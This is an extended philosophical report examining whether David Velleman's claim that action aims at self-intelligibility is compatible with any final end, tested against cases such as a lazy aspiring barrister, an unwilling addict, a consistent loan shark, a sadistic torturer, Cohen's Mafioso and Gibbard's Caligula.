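# Whether an aim at intelligibility is compatible with any final end

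## What it means to say that action aims at making sense

Constitutivism is the view, in ethics and the philosophy of action, that standards for action follow from what it is to act or to be an agent. A constitutivist starts from the difference between doing something and having something happen in one's body, rather than from a list of duties that people must then be given reasons to care about. He argues that anyone who acts thereby takes on a standard that his actions can meet or miss. David Velleman, a philosopher at New York University, has worked on one version of the view since the 1980s. He holds that every action aims, besides its particular purpose, at making sense to the agent who performs it. *How We Get Along* (Velleman 2009) draws that work together and builds an account of morality on it.

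Critics object that the aim of making sense excludes almost nothing. A consistent villain makes sense to himself, and so, it seems, does a person who cares only about one odd project. If the critics are right, the aim is compatible with any final end, meaning anything a person might want for its own sake. Whether they are right depends on what exactly the aim is, and readers can easily mistake it for something grander or more self-absorbed than Velleman intends.

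### Constitutive aims

The approach could resolve an old dispute about reasons. Bernard Williams argued that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it connects with something he already wants or could come to want through sound deliberation. Reasons then vary with temperament, and someone who cares nothing for others may have no reason to help them. On the opposing view, some considerations are reasons for everyone, and anyone unmoved by them is irrational. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, thought this second view hard to defend, because its supporters must specify which considerations have this status and justify the choice. He proposed looking instead for a single inclination that someone must have to be an agent at all. Reasons based on that inclination would depend on a motive, as Williams wanted, but would still apply to every agent.

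An inclination like that supplies a constitutive aim. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, says that an activity constitutively aims at a goal if and only if every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. In chess, the stock example, someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to reach checkmate, or at least a draw, is not playing chess. A player may also have an aim that conflicts with this one, like the adult Velleman mentions who wants to lose because his opponent is a sensitive eight-year-old. Even he has to keep up some pursuit of checkmate, however feeble, or the child will complain that he has stopped playing.

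Getting from an aim to a standard requires one more premise, which Katsafanas calls Success. If an activity aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for the activity and generates reasons. In chess, for example, a player has reason to make a move that brings checkmate nearer.

Some philosophers who are friendly to constitutivism distrust this premise. Singh objects in *What's in an Aim?* that "success" here means only getting what one aims at, which is a description and carries no authority. A shared aim would explain why the standard applies to all agents, but not why it has authority over any of them. This is a serious objection to Velleman's account of where normativity comes from. It does not affect which ends an agent with the aim can have, or how well those ends serve the aim, so the test cases do not depend on answering it.

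### The model: belief and truth

Velleman models his account of action on belief. There are several ways of regarding a proposition as true. A lawyer supposes, for the sake of argument, that the witness lied. A boy imagines that he is slaying a dragon. Both treat the proposition as a report of how things are, unlike someone who wishes it were true, but neither believes it. Velleman argues that the difference lies in the aim. People suppose things to explore a possibility, and imagine things for amusement or to satisfy a desire vicariously. To believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Someone who accepts it without that aim is supposing or imagining it, rather than believing it carelessly.

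The believer need not have the aim in mind. It may belong to his cognitive faculties, which form and revise what he accepts in response to evidence while he thinks about the weather. The aim also does not require anyone to collect truths. A rational person does not memorise the telephone directory to have more true beliefs, because he first needs some reason to hold an opinion on a topic. On this account, evidence is a reason for belief because it indicates truth.

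Velleman later withdrew part of the model because of an argument by the philosopher Nishi Shah, which Singh recounts. Someone who asks himself whether to believe that it is raining immediately finds himself asking whether it is raining, and only evidence about rain bears on the answer. A disposition towards truth strong enough to explain this would rule out wishful thinking, which plainly occurs, while one weak enough to allow wishful thinking would not explain why only evidence counts when people deliberate. In a joint paper of 2005, Shah and Velleman gave up the idea that belief aims at truth as a person aims at a goal. But Velleman (2014), in *Symposium on How We Get Along*, still described intelligibility as a standard for action in the same way that truth is a standard for belief. The comparison shows what kind of claim he is making about action, but it supports that claim less strongly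 than it did in 1996.

### From a reflex to a good cry

Just as a daydream is acceptance without the aim at truth, a reflex is Velleman's example of behaviour without the aim of action. A child knocks a glass off a table, and a man's hand shoots out and catches it before he has fully realised that it is falling. The movement has a goal, to save the glass, so having a goal cannot be what makes behaviour an action. Then an older child picks up the glass, smirks, and tells him to catch. The man makes the same movement towards the same goal, but this time he directs it. Velleman compares action to work under management, which involves managing the work as well as doing it.

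The man has a standing inclination to know what he is doing, which holds him back from acting on any motive until he has accepted some idea of what he is about to do. Once he has accepted that he will catch the glass, the same inclination also helps move him to catch it, because catching it makes the idea true. His knowledge therefore comes before the movement and helps to cause it, whereas in the reflex case he learned what his hand was doing by watching it. The 1996 paper describes the aim behind this process as autonomy, or conscious control. *How We Get Along* describes it as self-understanding, the agent's grasp of what he is doing and why. An action that serves this aim is intelligible, meaning that the agent's own motives, traits, beliefs and circumstances explain it.

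Katsafanas illustrates the inclination with an example. He wants a cup of coffee and knows that he does. If he went to the kitchen and poured one, he would know what he was doing, but he would not if he emptied the pot down the sink instead. His wish to know what he is doing therefore favours pouring a cup.

In Katsafanas's reconstruction, the argument that people have such a wish begins with an observation associated with Elizabeth Anscombe, that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Velleman thinks the best explanation is that they want this knowledge and get it by forming expectations about their own behaviour, which they then fulfil. If every intentional action comes about in that way, the wish is part of what makes an action an action. Many readers have balked at this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason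 and the Structure of Actions* describes their response as incredulity, and notes that Velleman has moved from speaking of one desire among others to speaking of a drive that belongs to the structure of the mind.

Velleman also appeals to social psychology. Experimenters have found that people come to believe what they have been induced to assert, and display emotions they have been induced to ascribe to themselves. The encyclopedia's entry raises the difficulty that the subjects do not notice the process and dislike hearing about it, so it seems to depend on their failing to understand what they are doing. Velleman replies that experimenters have to mislead people to make the process visible, and that in ordinary life the process brings character, self-conception and conduct into real agreement. The experiments suggest a pressure towards consistency with one's picture of oneself, but no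 experiment of this kind could establish the much larger claim that this pressure is present in every action and is what makes it an action.

*How We Get Along* begins with a more persuasive case. A person is sobbing uncontrollably from grief. He is not yet performing an action, and at first he may not even realise that he is crying. Then he gets hold of himself and settles down to have a good cry. The grief is the same, and the tears may be too, but according to Velleman he now sees what he is crying about, and crying strikes him as what it makes sense to do. If he had asked himself why he was crying and found no answer, the tears would have tapered off. Because he has an answer, he carries on. Now that he knows what he is doing, it is up to him whether to continue, and he is crying for a reason.

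A grieving person's idea of crying also shapes the way he cries. Phil Clark mentions sniffling into tissues, rending one's garments and shouting lamentations as some of the forms the crying might take (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues 2014, *Abstracta*, Special Issue VII). Velleman likens the person to an improvising actor whose part is himself. The person feels real grief, and he expresses it as someone like him would in his situation.

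### An aim that supplies no end

Velleman calls the drive towards self-understanding a second-order motive, meaning one concerned with how a person acts on their other motives. When someone has a good cry, grief is still what moves them, and the drive towards self-understanding can only reinforce or oppose that grief.

The book compares the aim of making sense to the aim of being efficient. Nobody can aim only at efficiency, because a person needs something else to do efficiently. A cook chops onions to make soup rather than to be efficient, though he also wants to chop them without wasting time. In the same way, people close the door to keep warm and put on their glasses to read, and in doing so they also seek to act in ways they can understand.

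According to Velleman, an agent aims to do things only if they make sense. Making sense is not sufficient, because the agent also needs some motive for doing the thing, just as a believer needs some interest in the topic. The aim therefore does not give an agent anything to want. A person without hunger, ambition, affection or fear would get no project from his wish to understand himself. His ends must come from somewhere else before the aim can count for or against them.

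The second-order reading also weakens an objection that occurs to most people who encounter the theory. In a review of *How We Get Along*, Hazlett (2009) describes unwrapping a bagel and taking a bite because he is hungry. His eating makes perfect sense, but he is not trying to do something that makes sense, and crediting him with that further motive is "one thought too many". The objection seems decisive against a conscious motive. But Velleman describes practical reasoning as the conscious tip of a largely unconscious process, which could go unnoticed while all goes well. Hazlett would presumably stop if he found himself chewing the wrapper, which shows that some check on intelligibility is possible without self-absorption. A defender of Velleman must still show that the check was running all along.

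In the symposium by Clark and colleagues, Clark suggested that actions might share no general aim of making sense. Someone searching for keys aims to find the keys, and someone searching for a dog aims to find the dog, but there need be nothing that all searchers aim to find. Similarly, a person making shrimp Alfredo might aim only to make sense as regards shrimp Alfredo, while another person aims to make sense as regards something else. Velleman answered that such a narrow aim could play no part in a choice. Someone choosing between cooking and going out, for example, is not yet aiming to cook intelligibly, but aims to do whichever makes more sense.

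Aiming at what makes more sense means ranking the actions open to an agent. If the aim only ruled out actions that the agent couldn't explain to himself, the critics would have little left to show. Since it also ranks the rest, a critic has to show both that a villain can understand his villainy and that nothing else open to him would make more sense to him.

### Reasons, and why "making sense" does not mean "right"

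Reasons for belief indicate truth, and on the parallel theory reasons for action indicate what would make sense, because they are considerations in light of which an action would be explicable to the agent. In Velleman's account of the man and the glass, the man thinks that he wants to save the glass and that he could save it by putting out his hand, and he concludes that he will put out his hand. His first thought is usually taken to express the desire that moves him, but Velleman takes it to express his recognition that he has the desire. The desire also moved his hand in the reflex case, when he did no reasoning. Recognising the desire allows him to think of the movement as saving the glass, which gives him an idea of his action that he can then make true.

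On this theory, a fact about a person's habits or temperament could also be a reason for him to act, because such facts also explain what people do. For example, a man's shyness can be a reason for him to leave a party early, because it helps to make his leaving intelligible.

As Clark and colleagues report, an action makes sense in Velleman's usage when it can be explained in terms of folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of wants, beliefs, moods and traits with which people trace behaviour to its causes. This differs from ordinary English, where "it makes sense to sell the house" usually means that selling would be wise. A man who slams a door in a rage has done something that makes sense in Velleman's usage, even if it was unwise. Velleman then defines reasons in terms of this explanatory notion, and what is appropriate or right for an agent to do in terms of reasons.

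If "makes sense" already meant "has good reasons behind it", defining reasons in terms of making sense would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the explanation that makes sense of an action must be the sort that would account for any other matter of fact, and that in the basic case it is causal: desires explain actions because they cause them. In his later work, Velleman adds that an action can make sense because it is in character, or because it is the next step in a familiar sequence of emotions, as when anger follows the denial of a loss.

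In the basic sense used here, an action makes sense if the agent's psychology explains it, whether or not he sees any good in it. This report calls that causal intelligibility. Anscombe held a stronger view, here called evaluative intelligibility, on which we can understand something as an action only if it has a point, some respect in which the agent finds it desirable. Velleman did not make this a requirement for action, arguing that people can act for ends they themselves think bad, and that a theory on which all action aims at something the agent thinks good would rule out such perversity by definition. His choice makes the critics' objection possible, because if an action had to be right, or even seem good to the agent, in order to make sense, some villains' actions would not make sense.

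### Three questions in one

Whether an aim at intelligibility is compatible with any final end involves at least three questions. Can an agent with this aim have the end? Does he fall short of the aim's standard by pursuing the end? Does the aim push him away from the end over time?

Someone who aims at truth can still have false beliefs, and the aim does not always tend to correct them. Suppose a man thinks his train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. His belief falls short of the standard for belief, and if he keeps looking at timetables, his aim at truth will tend to rid him of the mistake. Suppose he also has a false belief about what some medieval king ate on a certain morning. It falls short of the standard just as surely, but no evidence will ever turn up, and nothing presses him to give it up.

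With ends, a critic's easiest task is to show that an end is possible, since he needs only one coherent agent who has it. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also a claim about possibility, namely that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. The standard is comparative, so whether an agent falls short of it depends on the rest of his psychology and on his alternatives, and may be a matter of degree.

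Pressure on ends over time is a separate matter, and Velleman's hopes for morality rest on it. In *Acting*, the opening chapter of Velleman (2009), he says that rational agency does not mandate moral patterns of life but induces them gradually and contingently, which is why he calls practical reasoning "pro-moral". Clark points out in a note that this could be true even if all of a person's reasons depend on desires he merely happens to have. The drive towards self-understanding might slowly change what people want, even though none of them had a reason at the outset to want anything else. An end can therefore meet the standard now and still be one that the aim will gradually weaken.

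This report will apply all three questions to six agents: a lazy person with ambitions, a consistent villain, a person devoted to one strange end, a person who adopts a self-conception to fit an end, a deceiver who lives among others, and a machine whose only goal is paperclips.

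## The lazy person with ambitions

Suppose a woman wants to become a barrister. She has paid for the course, bought the textbooks and told her friends. She is also lazy, and most evenings she lies on the sofa instead of studying. Her laziness frustrates her ambition, which in turn keeps her from enjoying her rest. Of the six agents, she seems the most likely to get some guidance from an aim at making sense, because she can see that something is wrong without borrowing anyone else's moral standard.

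Her case is awkward for Velleman because his theory lets traits like the party guest's shyness serve as reasons. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) treats this as a strength. People often justify what they do without citing a means to an end. One man whistles because he is happy, another refuses wine because he doesn't drink, and a third arrives early because he is punctual, which is reason enough even if he isn't trying to gain anything by it. But her laziness explains an evening on the sofa just as well as his punctuality explains an early arrival.

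On Velleman's account, a justifying reason cites something that already moves the agent, so the woman's laziness seems to give her a reason to stay on the sofa as well as explaining why she does. Velleman does separate explaining from justifying, since Parkinson's disease can be the reason why a man trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. But the man would tremble whatever he understood about his disease, whereas the woman's thought that she is lazy can help to keep her on the sofa, much as the grieving person's grasp of his grief helped to keep him crying.

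### The argument for reform

In *How We Get Along*, Velleman argues that someone in this conflicted state could make her life simpler, and so easier for her to understand, by getting rid of her laziness. This is because, on his account, a reason against an action is a consideration that makes the action hard to understand. For example, Velleman imagines one of his critics, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, shopping for shoes he knows he doesn't need. The thought that he doesn't need them makes it harder for him to see why he is in the shop.

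The would-be barrister will find her evening puzzling however she spends it, because resting conflicts with her ambition and studying conflicts with her laziness. If she weren't lazy, she would study because she wants to be a barrister, and nothing else about her would make that puzzling. The aim of making sense therefore seems to favour overcoming her laziness.

The argument doesn't assume that laziness is bad or that law is a worthwhile career. This appeals to constitutivists, who hope to derive standards from agency alone. Philosophers who base reasons on desires can reach a similar verdict with a shorter argument. Michael Bukoski points out that even they should deny that lazy people always have most reason to be lazy. When laziness interferes with ends that a person values more, she fails to take the means to her own ends by indulging it. But this verdict requires her to value the career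 more than resting. Velleman's argument doesn't rank the two, so he can't appeal to a ranking to explain why she should give up the laziness rather than the ambition.

His treatment of decision theory has the same feature. Decision theorists set axioms for preferences. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Velleman holds that such axioms are norms of rationality because preferences that satisfy them always fit a unified description, which gives the agent a kind of self-knowledge. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. No ranking of the drinks fits his preferences. Reversing any one of the three would produce a ranking, but the axioms do not determine which one he should reverse.

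The woman on the sofa may be drawn to both the sofa and the books and still rank her options consistently, so she need not violate any axiom of decision theory. The argument for reform therefore requires more unity than decision theory does, and it still needs a way to choose between repairs.

### Dropping the ambitions instead

Clea Rees, a philosopher at Cardiff University, points out that Velleman's argument assumes either that the woman cannot abandon her frustrated ambitions or that abandoning them would make less sense than overcoming her laziness. Rees doubts that overcoming an acknowledged vice always makes more sense than the alternatives, but she does not pursue the point.

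The doubt seems well founded. Suppose the woman sells her textbooks, tells her friends that the law was never really for her, and goes back to the sofa. She can now easily explain her evenings, because she likes resting and no longer has an ambition that makes it puzzling. She has gained the simplicity that was supposed to be a reason to reform, with much less effort than reform would take.

Velleman compares action with belief, which aims at truth. If a man believes both that his train leaves at eight and that it leaves at nine, he has to give up one of the beliefs, and he can check the timetable to find out which. An aim at truth directs him to something outside his beliefs that can settle the conflict. An aim at causal intelligibility directs the woman to her own motives, traits and circumstances, which include both of the things in conflict, so it gives her no comparable way to settle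 it. An aim at evaluative intelligibility, which Velleman did not adopt, might have helped her. If she saw some good in practising law and none in another evening on the sofa, only studying would fully make sense.

The rest of her psychology may still favour one side. Perhaps she chose her flat to be near the courts, reads judgments for pleasure, and made most of her friends through the law. Giving up the ambition would then leave much of her life unexplained, and her laziness would fit poorly with the rest of her motives. Or perhaps she took the ambition over from her father and is otherwise easygoing, so that the ambition fits poorly instead. The aim gives a definite answer in both cases, and that answer depends on which motive fits better with her others. The worth of a legal career matters only through what she happens to care about.

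She might also keep both motives. As Hazlett notes, Velleman himself argues that inconsistency and ambivalence are not always vices. Most people have met someone who talks for years about a career and never opens a book, and had no trouble understanding him. Velleman's picture of a unified agent does not exclude such a person. He compares the unified agent to an improvising actor who sincerely and knowingly portrays himself, whereas Plato thought that a rational agent needs cooperation between the parts of his soul, and Harry Frankfurt thinks that he must identify with some parts of himself. A person who is torn, and knows it, could portray himself in the way Velleman describes. The conflict makes the woman's life more complicated to explain but not unintelligible, so the pressure on her to resolve it may be quite weak.

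### Most reason to be lazy now

Bukoski has a different objection, which would hold even if Velleman could show that the woman should give up her laziness. The argument for reform compares two characters she might have, but tonight she has only one of them, and she has to choose between lying on the sofa and studying. On Velleman's theory, if laziness dominates her present character, she has most reason to be lazy now, however much simpler her life would be with a different one.

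A defender can fairly reply that her ambition is also part of her present character. Whether resting makes more sense tonight depends on the details, and studying may make more sense if she has always managed to get up for her classes. But if she has spent a hundred evenings on the sofa, one more fits the pattern, and each failure makes the next easier to explain. On this theory, her record of failing would strengthen her reason to fail again, whereas most of her friends would take it as a reason to try something new.

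Velleman might attribute this reaction to the prejudice he thinks philosophers have in favour of means-end reasoning, but that doesn't seem right. Someone can accept that punctuality justifies an early arrival, with no further end in view, and still hear "I'm lazy" as an admission rather than a justification. Bukoski's objection is a good objection to Velleman's account of reasons, and the argument for reform does not rebut it.

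### The rational dead end

Velleman recognises that the woman may be unable to reform. To become less lazy she would have to make a sustained effort, which is unlikely given her present character. Each step towards reform may therefore make less sense to her than another evening on the sofa, even though the reformed life would make more sense than her present one. Velleman calls this a "rational dead end". She is like a walker who only ever steps uphill and so stays on top of a small hill, although there is a mountain across the valley.

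Hazlett concludes more generally that, on his reading of Velleman, practical reason never requires people to change in ways that would not make sense given how they now see themselves. If they cannot make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles, for instance, they should not give those roles up. People do change, but on this view they always have some reason not to. The aim that seemed to favour the woman's reform can therefore also count against her taking the first step.

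One way out is to acquire a trait by acting it out, which Velleman describes in his replies to critics. A man tells himself that he is brave to steel his nerves, and thinking so helps make him brave. The woman might start to think of herself as someone who studies on Tuesdays, and after studying on enough Tuesdays she would be right. But Velleman also says that people who are used to thinking ahead of the facts about themselves can fail to notice when the facts no longer come to match their thoughts, and this is how he explains weakness of will. The lazier the woman is, the more likely she is to fail at this method. If she fails, she will have expected to study but rested instead, and she will understand herself less well than if she had expected to rest.

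Hazlett reports that Velleman also allows that people who experiment with a new way of life may begin by pretending. The lazy person could pretend to be industrious for a while and hope to become so. She would still need a motive for starting, most obviously her ambition. If her ambition is strong enough to make that first hour of study intelligible, she was never stuck. If it isn't, the aim at making sense cannot supply the missing motive, because it only reinforces or opposes motives she already has.

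### The unwilling addict

So far the woman has not sided with either her laziness or her ambition. Perhaps an agent who did take a side could settle which motive should give way. Bukoski discusses a case that tests this, the unwilling addict from Frankfurt's work on free will, who craves a drug, hates the craving, and wants it not to move her to act. The craving is part of her psychology even though she has disowned it.

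Bukoski argues that taking a drug may make sense for someone who disowns her craving for it, because the craving explains the action so well. On Velleman's theory, the craving therefore gives her a reason to take the drug. Many philosophers who base reasons on an agent's motives exclude motives from which she is alienated, so they would say the craving gives her no reason. Velleman wants to keep the connection between reasons and motives, so this implication of his theory is uncomfortable for him. Bukoski thinks an agent could be alienated even from the aim of self-understanding and regard it as unjustified.

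Her hatred of the craving counts for something, because it makes taking the drug harder to understand and going to a clinic easier to understand. Velleman adds that people who take a stand for or against something give themselves a general description of their conduct, and so an extra incentive to live up to it. But on this theory her stand is only one explanatory fact among others, and a strong enough craving could outweigh it. Her considered judgement does not settle the matter either. Velleman says that a person who lists her reasons may be wrong about which considerations are influencing her, and he uses this to explain how someone can act for reasons while doing what she thinks she has less reason to do. The addict may therefore be mistaken, on this theory, when she sincerely judges that she has most reason to abstain.

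The addict is a harder case for Velleman than the lazy woman. The lazy woman could decide that an easy life suits her, and an observer might agree. The addict has already decided against the craving, but her decision does less to determine what she has reason to do than most people would expect.

The addict and the aspiring barrister would both be easier to understand if one of their conflicting motives were gone, so the aim at intelligibility gives them some reason to change. But the addict could end the conflict either by recovering or by no longer minding the addiction, and the aspiring barrister could end hers either by qualifying or by giving up and selling her books. Which outcome makes more sense depends on the rest of the person's psychology. And since the argument for reform starts from a conflict, it doesn't apply to someone whose motives already agree, including the people with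 settled vices who, Rees argues, would make less sense to themselves if they reformed.

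## The consistent villain

A man lends money at ruinous rates to people who can't borrow anywhere else, and when they fall behind he goes round to frighten them. He enjoys the visits and isn't ashamed of them. He doesn't tell himself that he is providing a service, and he has never wanted to be kinder. Unlike the would-be barrister on her sofa, who could see that her motives conflicted, the loan shark has motives that agree, so an argument for reform that starts from a conflict doesn't apply to him.

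Characters like him are the main reason why critics think that an aim at making sense excludes almost nothing. Their objection runs as follows:

1. An action makes sense to an agent to the extent that he can explain it by his own motives, traits, beliefs and circumstances.
2. A villain can explain his villainy in this way, because greed and cruelty explain greedy and cruel acts.
3. A consistent villain has no motives or traits that pull against his villainy, so nothing about him makes it puzzling, and nothing about him would explain his acting decently instead.
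4. So his villainy makes complete sense to him, and more sense than any decent alternative.
5. So he fully meets the standard that the aim of making sense sets for action.

Velleman's standard ranks an agent's options by how intelligible they are, so the critics must show that acting badly is more intelligible for the villain than the decent alternatives. This is true of the loan shark, who wants money and likes frightening people, because neither fact would explain his tearing up a debt.

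The villain is a problem for Velleman even if his theory of action is right and every action aims at making sense. Some critics reject that theory. Rees (2014), for example, argues in *Are intelligible agents square?* that a person can deliberately act in ways that fit neither her own picture of herself nor anyone else's.

### How much of this Velleman accepts

Velleman accepts the definition of making sense, since it is his own. He also cannot easily deny that villains can explain what they do, because on his account an explanation traces conduct to motives and habits, whether or not they are decent.

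He could still argue that every villain is in conflict with himself. Kant did, on grounds that don't depend on what the villain wants. Velleman (2020) explains in *Self to Self* that Kant thought every immoral act involves a contradiction, either in conception or in the will. For example, a man who borrows money on a promise he means to break relies on a practice of promising that could not exist if everyone did the same.

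In answering his critics, Velleman says his theory carries out Kant's strategy with intelligibility in place of universalizability. He calls the differences minor, but they are large for the loan shark. The loan shark can fail Kant's test even if all his desires agree, because it compares his conduct with a world in which everyone behaves as he does. Velleman's standard compares his conduct with his own psychology, which it matches.

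Velleman thinks that there is rational pressure in favour of morality, but that it may not prevail. Hazlett quotes his description of this view as a "middle ground between Williams and Kant", since Kant held that immorality is always irrational and Williams that reason leaves morality optional. Velleman can therefore agree that some villains have most reason to do some of the villainous things they do. He could still hold that the aim of making sense counts against every villain's villainy, just as a tax on sugar counts against buying sweets even for someone who goes on buying them. The critics object that this aim doesn't count against the consistent villain's villainy at all.

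*The Constitution of Constitutivism* (Leffler, 2019) makes an observation that supports the critics. On Velleman's view, everyone aims at self-understanding, but people who understand themselves differently can be subject to different norms. The loan shark and his debtor share this aim, but the loan shark gets norms from it that suit a loan shark. Velleman expects people who live together to converge on norms over time, which may matter to a villain who needs others to understand him, but this doesn't show that the loan shark understands himself any less well now.

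The standard does count against a villain who deceives himself. In her exchange with Velleman, the philosopher Tamar Schapiro points to his claim that the characteristic failure of agency is inauthenticity, or playing false with oneself. A prison interrogator might tell himself that he hurts people to get information, when he already has the information and hurts them because he likes it. He doesn't understand what he is doing, so he falls short of the standard. But he could correct this either by stopping or by admitting to himself that he likes it, and the admission would make him as candid as the loan shark.

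### Making more sense by getting worse

Rees claims that some vicious people would make no more sense, to themselves or to others, if they reformed. Rees also claims that a person may make more sense to herself and others by becoming more vicious. Both claims strengthen the objection.

The loan shark illustrates the first claim. If he forgave a debt tomorrow, he would wonder why he had done it, and the debtor would suspect a trick. If he kept forgiving debts for long enough, he might come to see himself as generous, and his generosity would then make sense to him. But after a bewildering year, he would understand himself only as well as he already does.

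To illustrate the other claim, imagine a second lender who is just as greedy, except that he lets off anyone with small children. He can't say why. He doesn't like children, he has none, and the exception costs him money. This exception is the least intelligible thing about him. By Velleman's argument against laziness, this lender would do well to get rid of his one scruple.

A defender could reply that the lender should try to understand the scruple before he drops it. Perhaps he was a hungry child himself and has avoided thinking about it. If he faced the memory, the exception would make sense, and he might begin to see other debtors in the same light. This could happen, but only if something in his past explains the scruple. If nothing does, or if it is only a superstition he picked up from a former partner, the aim of making sense favours ruthlessness.

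Stories don't clearly help the defender, because those about people who go from bad to worse are at least as familiar as those about people who reform. People understand each other partly through familiar plots, so the loan shark could perhaps make sense of forgiving debts as the start of his redemption, like a miser who repents. In a note, Rees wonders whether psychological explanations of conduct are entirely distinct from the kind that stories provide. If they aren't, the case for reform is stronger than a list of the loan shark's motives suggests. But stories can also make sense of carrying on. Audiences readily understand Macbeth when he finds himself so deep in blood that going back would be as tedious as going on.

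Hazlett gives an example in which the aim seems to count against decent behaviour. He imagines a committed racist who could make no sense of sharing a drinking fountain with people of a race she despises. On Velleman's theory, her contempt gives her a reason to walk past the fountain, and she would be acting out of character if she drank from it. Hazlett says only that this may or may not be a liability for the theory.

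Her contempt presumably rests on false beliefs, which a defender might fault because belief aims at truth. But a false belief explains an action just as well as a true one. A man who runs from a harmless snake because he thinks it is poisonous makes sense to himself. If the racist learned the truth about the people she despises, her contempt might fade, and drinking from the fountain would then be easy to understand. Until then, her aim of making sense of what she does gives her no reason to drink there and no special reason to learn the truth.

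The theory may not condemn the contempt itself either. Velleman extends his account from actions to feelings, holding that the admirable is what it makes sense to admire and the detestable is what it makes sense to detest. His examples don't suggest that prejudice will do badly by this standard. He says that one reason it can make sense to laugh at a joke is that it suits one's prejudices.

Justin D'Arms, another of the symposium's critics, objects that a feeling can make sense without being deserved. A man on a date laughs at a feeble story because he is attracted to the woman telling it. His laughter is intelligible, but the story isn't funny, even by his own standards. Velleman replies in part that the laughter is aimed at the story, while the woman's looks only help to cause it. This may deal with the man on the date, but it doesn't help with the racist, whose contempt is aimed at the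 people she despises and fits everything else she feels about them. Most people would say that her contempt is easy to understand and that nobody at the fountain deserves it. Velleman would need some standard besides intelligibility to say that it is undeserved.

### The torturer's reasons

In *On Knowing What One Is Doing* (2004), Jonathan Dancy tried to show that Velleman's theory generates monstrous reasons. Velleman had said that a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which the agent would know what he was doing. A torturer knows from his victim's screams that what he is doing is causing intolerable pain. Dancy asked why the screams don't therefore count as a reason for him to continue.

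Velleman replied that he had said nothing like this. Knowing what one is doing, in his sense, includes knowing why. A consideration is a reason only if it helps explain the action in terms of something that already moves the agent, so informing him of his effects isn't enough. Suppose a conscript tortures a prisoner because he is afraid of his sergeant. His fear explains what he is doing, but the prisoner's screams don't. If he also pities the prisoner, the screams make it harder for him to understand how he can go on, so they count against continuing.

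The reply answers Dancy's argument well, but it does not affect the case of the sadist. A torturer who wants his victim to suffer is already moved by that desire, and he can tell from the screams that he is getting what he wants. Together, the desire and the screams explain very well why he continues.

Velleman might object that the desire explains the action and the screams are only information about the victim, but his own account of how people think when they act makes the two hard to separate. In an appendix to *Self to Self*, he describes a reader who looks up from George Eliot's novel *Felix Holt*, thinks what a genius she was, and then wonders what else she wrote. The reader need not be thinking about himself at all, but his first thought expresses admiration, which makes his curiosity intelligible. Velleman concludes that an agent's thoughts before he acts can be entirely about the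 outside world while their logic depends on the attitudes they express. A sadist's thoughts could have the same structure. His thought about how loudly his victim is screaming expresses delight, which makes it intelligible that he should turn the screw again.

So the screams contribute to a reason to continue for the torturer who enjoys them, but they are not a reason for every torturer, contrary to what Dancy's argument implied. Many philosophers who base reasons on desires would have to say something similar, and Williams was prepared to say that a cruel man may have no reason to be kinder. The sadist is therefore no reason to prefer a desire-based view to Velleman's. He is more of an embarrassment to Velleman, though, because Velleman wanted a standard that applies to agents whatever their particular desires, and the sadist meets that standard.

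### The Mafioso and Caligula

Two older villains, both devised with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in mind, bear on the same point. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that obligations come from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being someone's mother or a citizen of a country. In her view, people who violate such an obligation risk no longer being who they take themselves to be.

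G. A. Cohen, in a response printed in the same book, described an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He doesn't think that someone's suffering is a reason to relieve it, or that making a promise is a reason to keep it. Sometimes the code requires him to do something hideous, and he is tempted to run away. He steels himself, because if he ran away he would lose his sense of who he is. Cohen argued that if obligations come from identity, the Mafioso is obliged to do the hideous thing.

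Korsgaard granted that the Mafioso has a kind of obligation. But she thought that if he kept asking why his code mattered, he would find that its importance depended on the value of his own humanity. This would commit him to valuing everyone else's humanity and to giving up his role. According to Brown, Kantian constructivists in general hold that practical identities get their authority from humanity in this way, though Brown thinks the argument fails. Velleman has argued that Korsgaard ends up conceding, in the Mafioso's case, that immorality is not always irrational. Her defenders reply that the Mafioso hasn't reflected enough.

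The Mafioso example applies easily to Velleman's theory. His pride and his loyalty to the code explain the hideous act, and he knows this. In the last step of her answer, Korsgaard imagines the Mafioso asking what makes his code valuable, and Velleman has no counterpart to that step. Someone who wants to make sense of himself in Velleman's way asks what explains his conduct, so he will think about his father, his friends and the street he grew up on. The longer he thinks, the better he will understand why he is about to do the hideous thing.

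Switching to evaluative intelligibility would not exclude the Mafioso either, since he sees a great deal of good in honour.

Cohen also objected to Korsgaard, in a passage that Downing quotes on a philosophy blog, that much of what he does wrong doesn't threaten his identity at all. If he gave nothing to help people dying far away, he might reflect morosely that such selfishness was typical of him. He might even lose his grip on himself if he suddenly found himself being very philanthropic. Cohen wrote this about identity, but it challenges a theory of intelligibility more directly. Calling a failing typical of yourself means finding it explicable, and losing your grip on yourself sounds very like ceasing to understand what you are doing.

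Allan Gibbard's villain is simpler than Cohen's. In a 1999 essay on Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Gibbard was asking whether living consistently leads to morality, and the example suggests that it doesn't. Sharon Street, who took up the character ten years later, holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from the values he starts with, and she accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. She thinks readers find this conclusion absurd largely because they picture an ordinary human tyrant, when someone with no other concern would be far stranger.

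The example of Gibbard's Caligula transfers less easily than that of the Mafioso from coherence to intelligibility. Coherence is a relation among his aims and plans, whereas intelligibility requires that his psychology explain what he does. His coherence secures a good part of this, since his one aim explains everything he does, but nothing explains the aim. A biographer of the real emperor could connect his cruelty with his fear of rivals, or with the years he spent in the household of Tiberius, under whom much of his family had died. Gibbard's figure has no other concerns that could make sense of his wanting people to suffer. A defender of Velleman might say that such a man understands each of his actions and still finds himself baffling. The objection doesn't need Caligula, though, because nobody could say this of the Mafioso or the loan shark, whose pride and greed are familiar to everyone.

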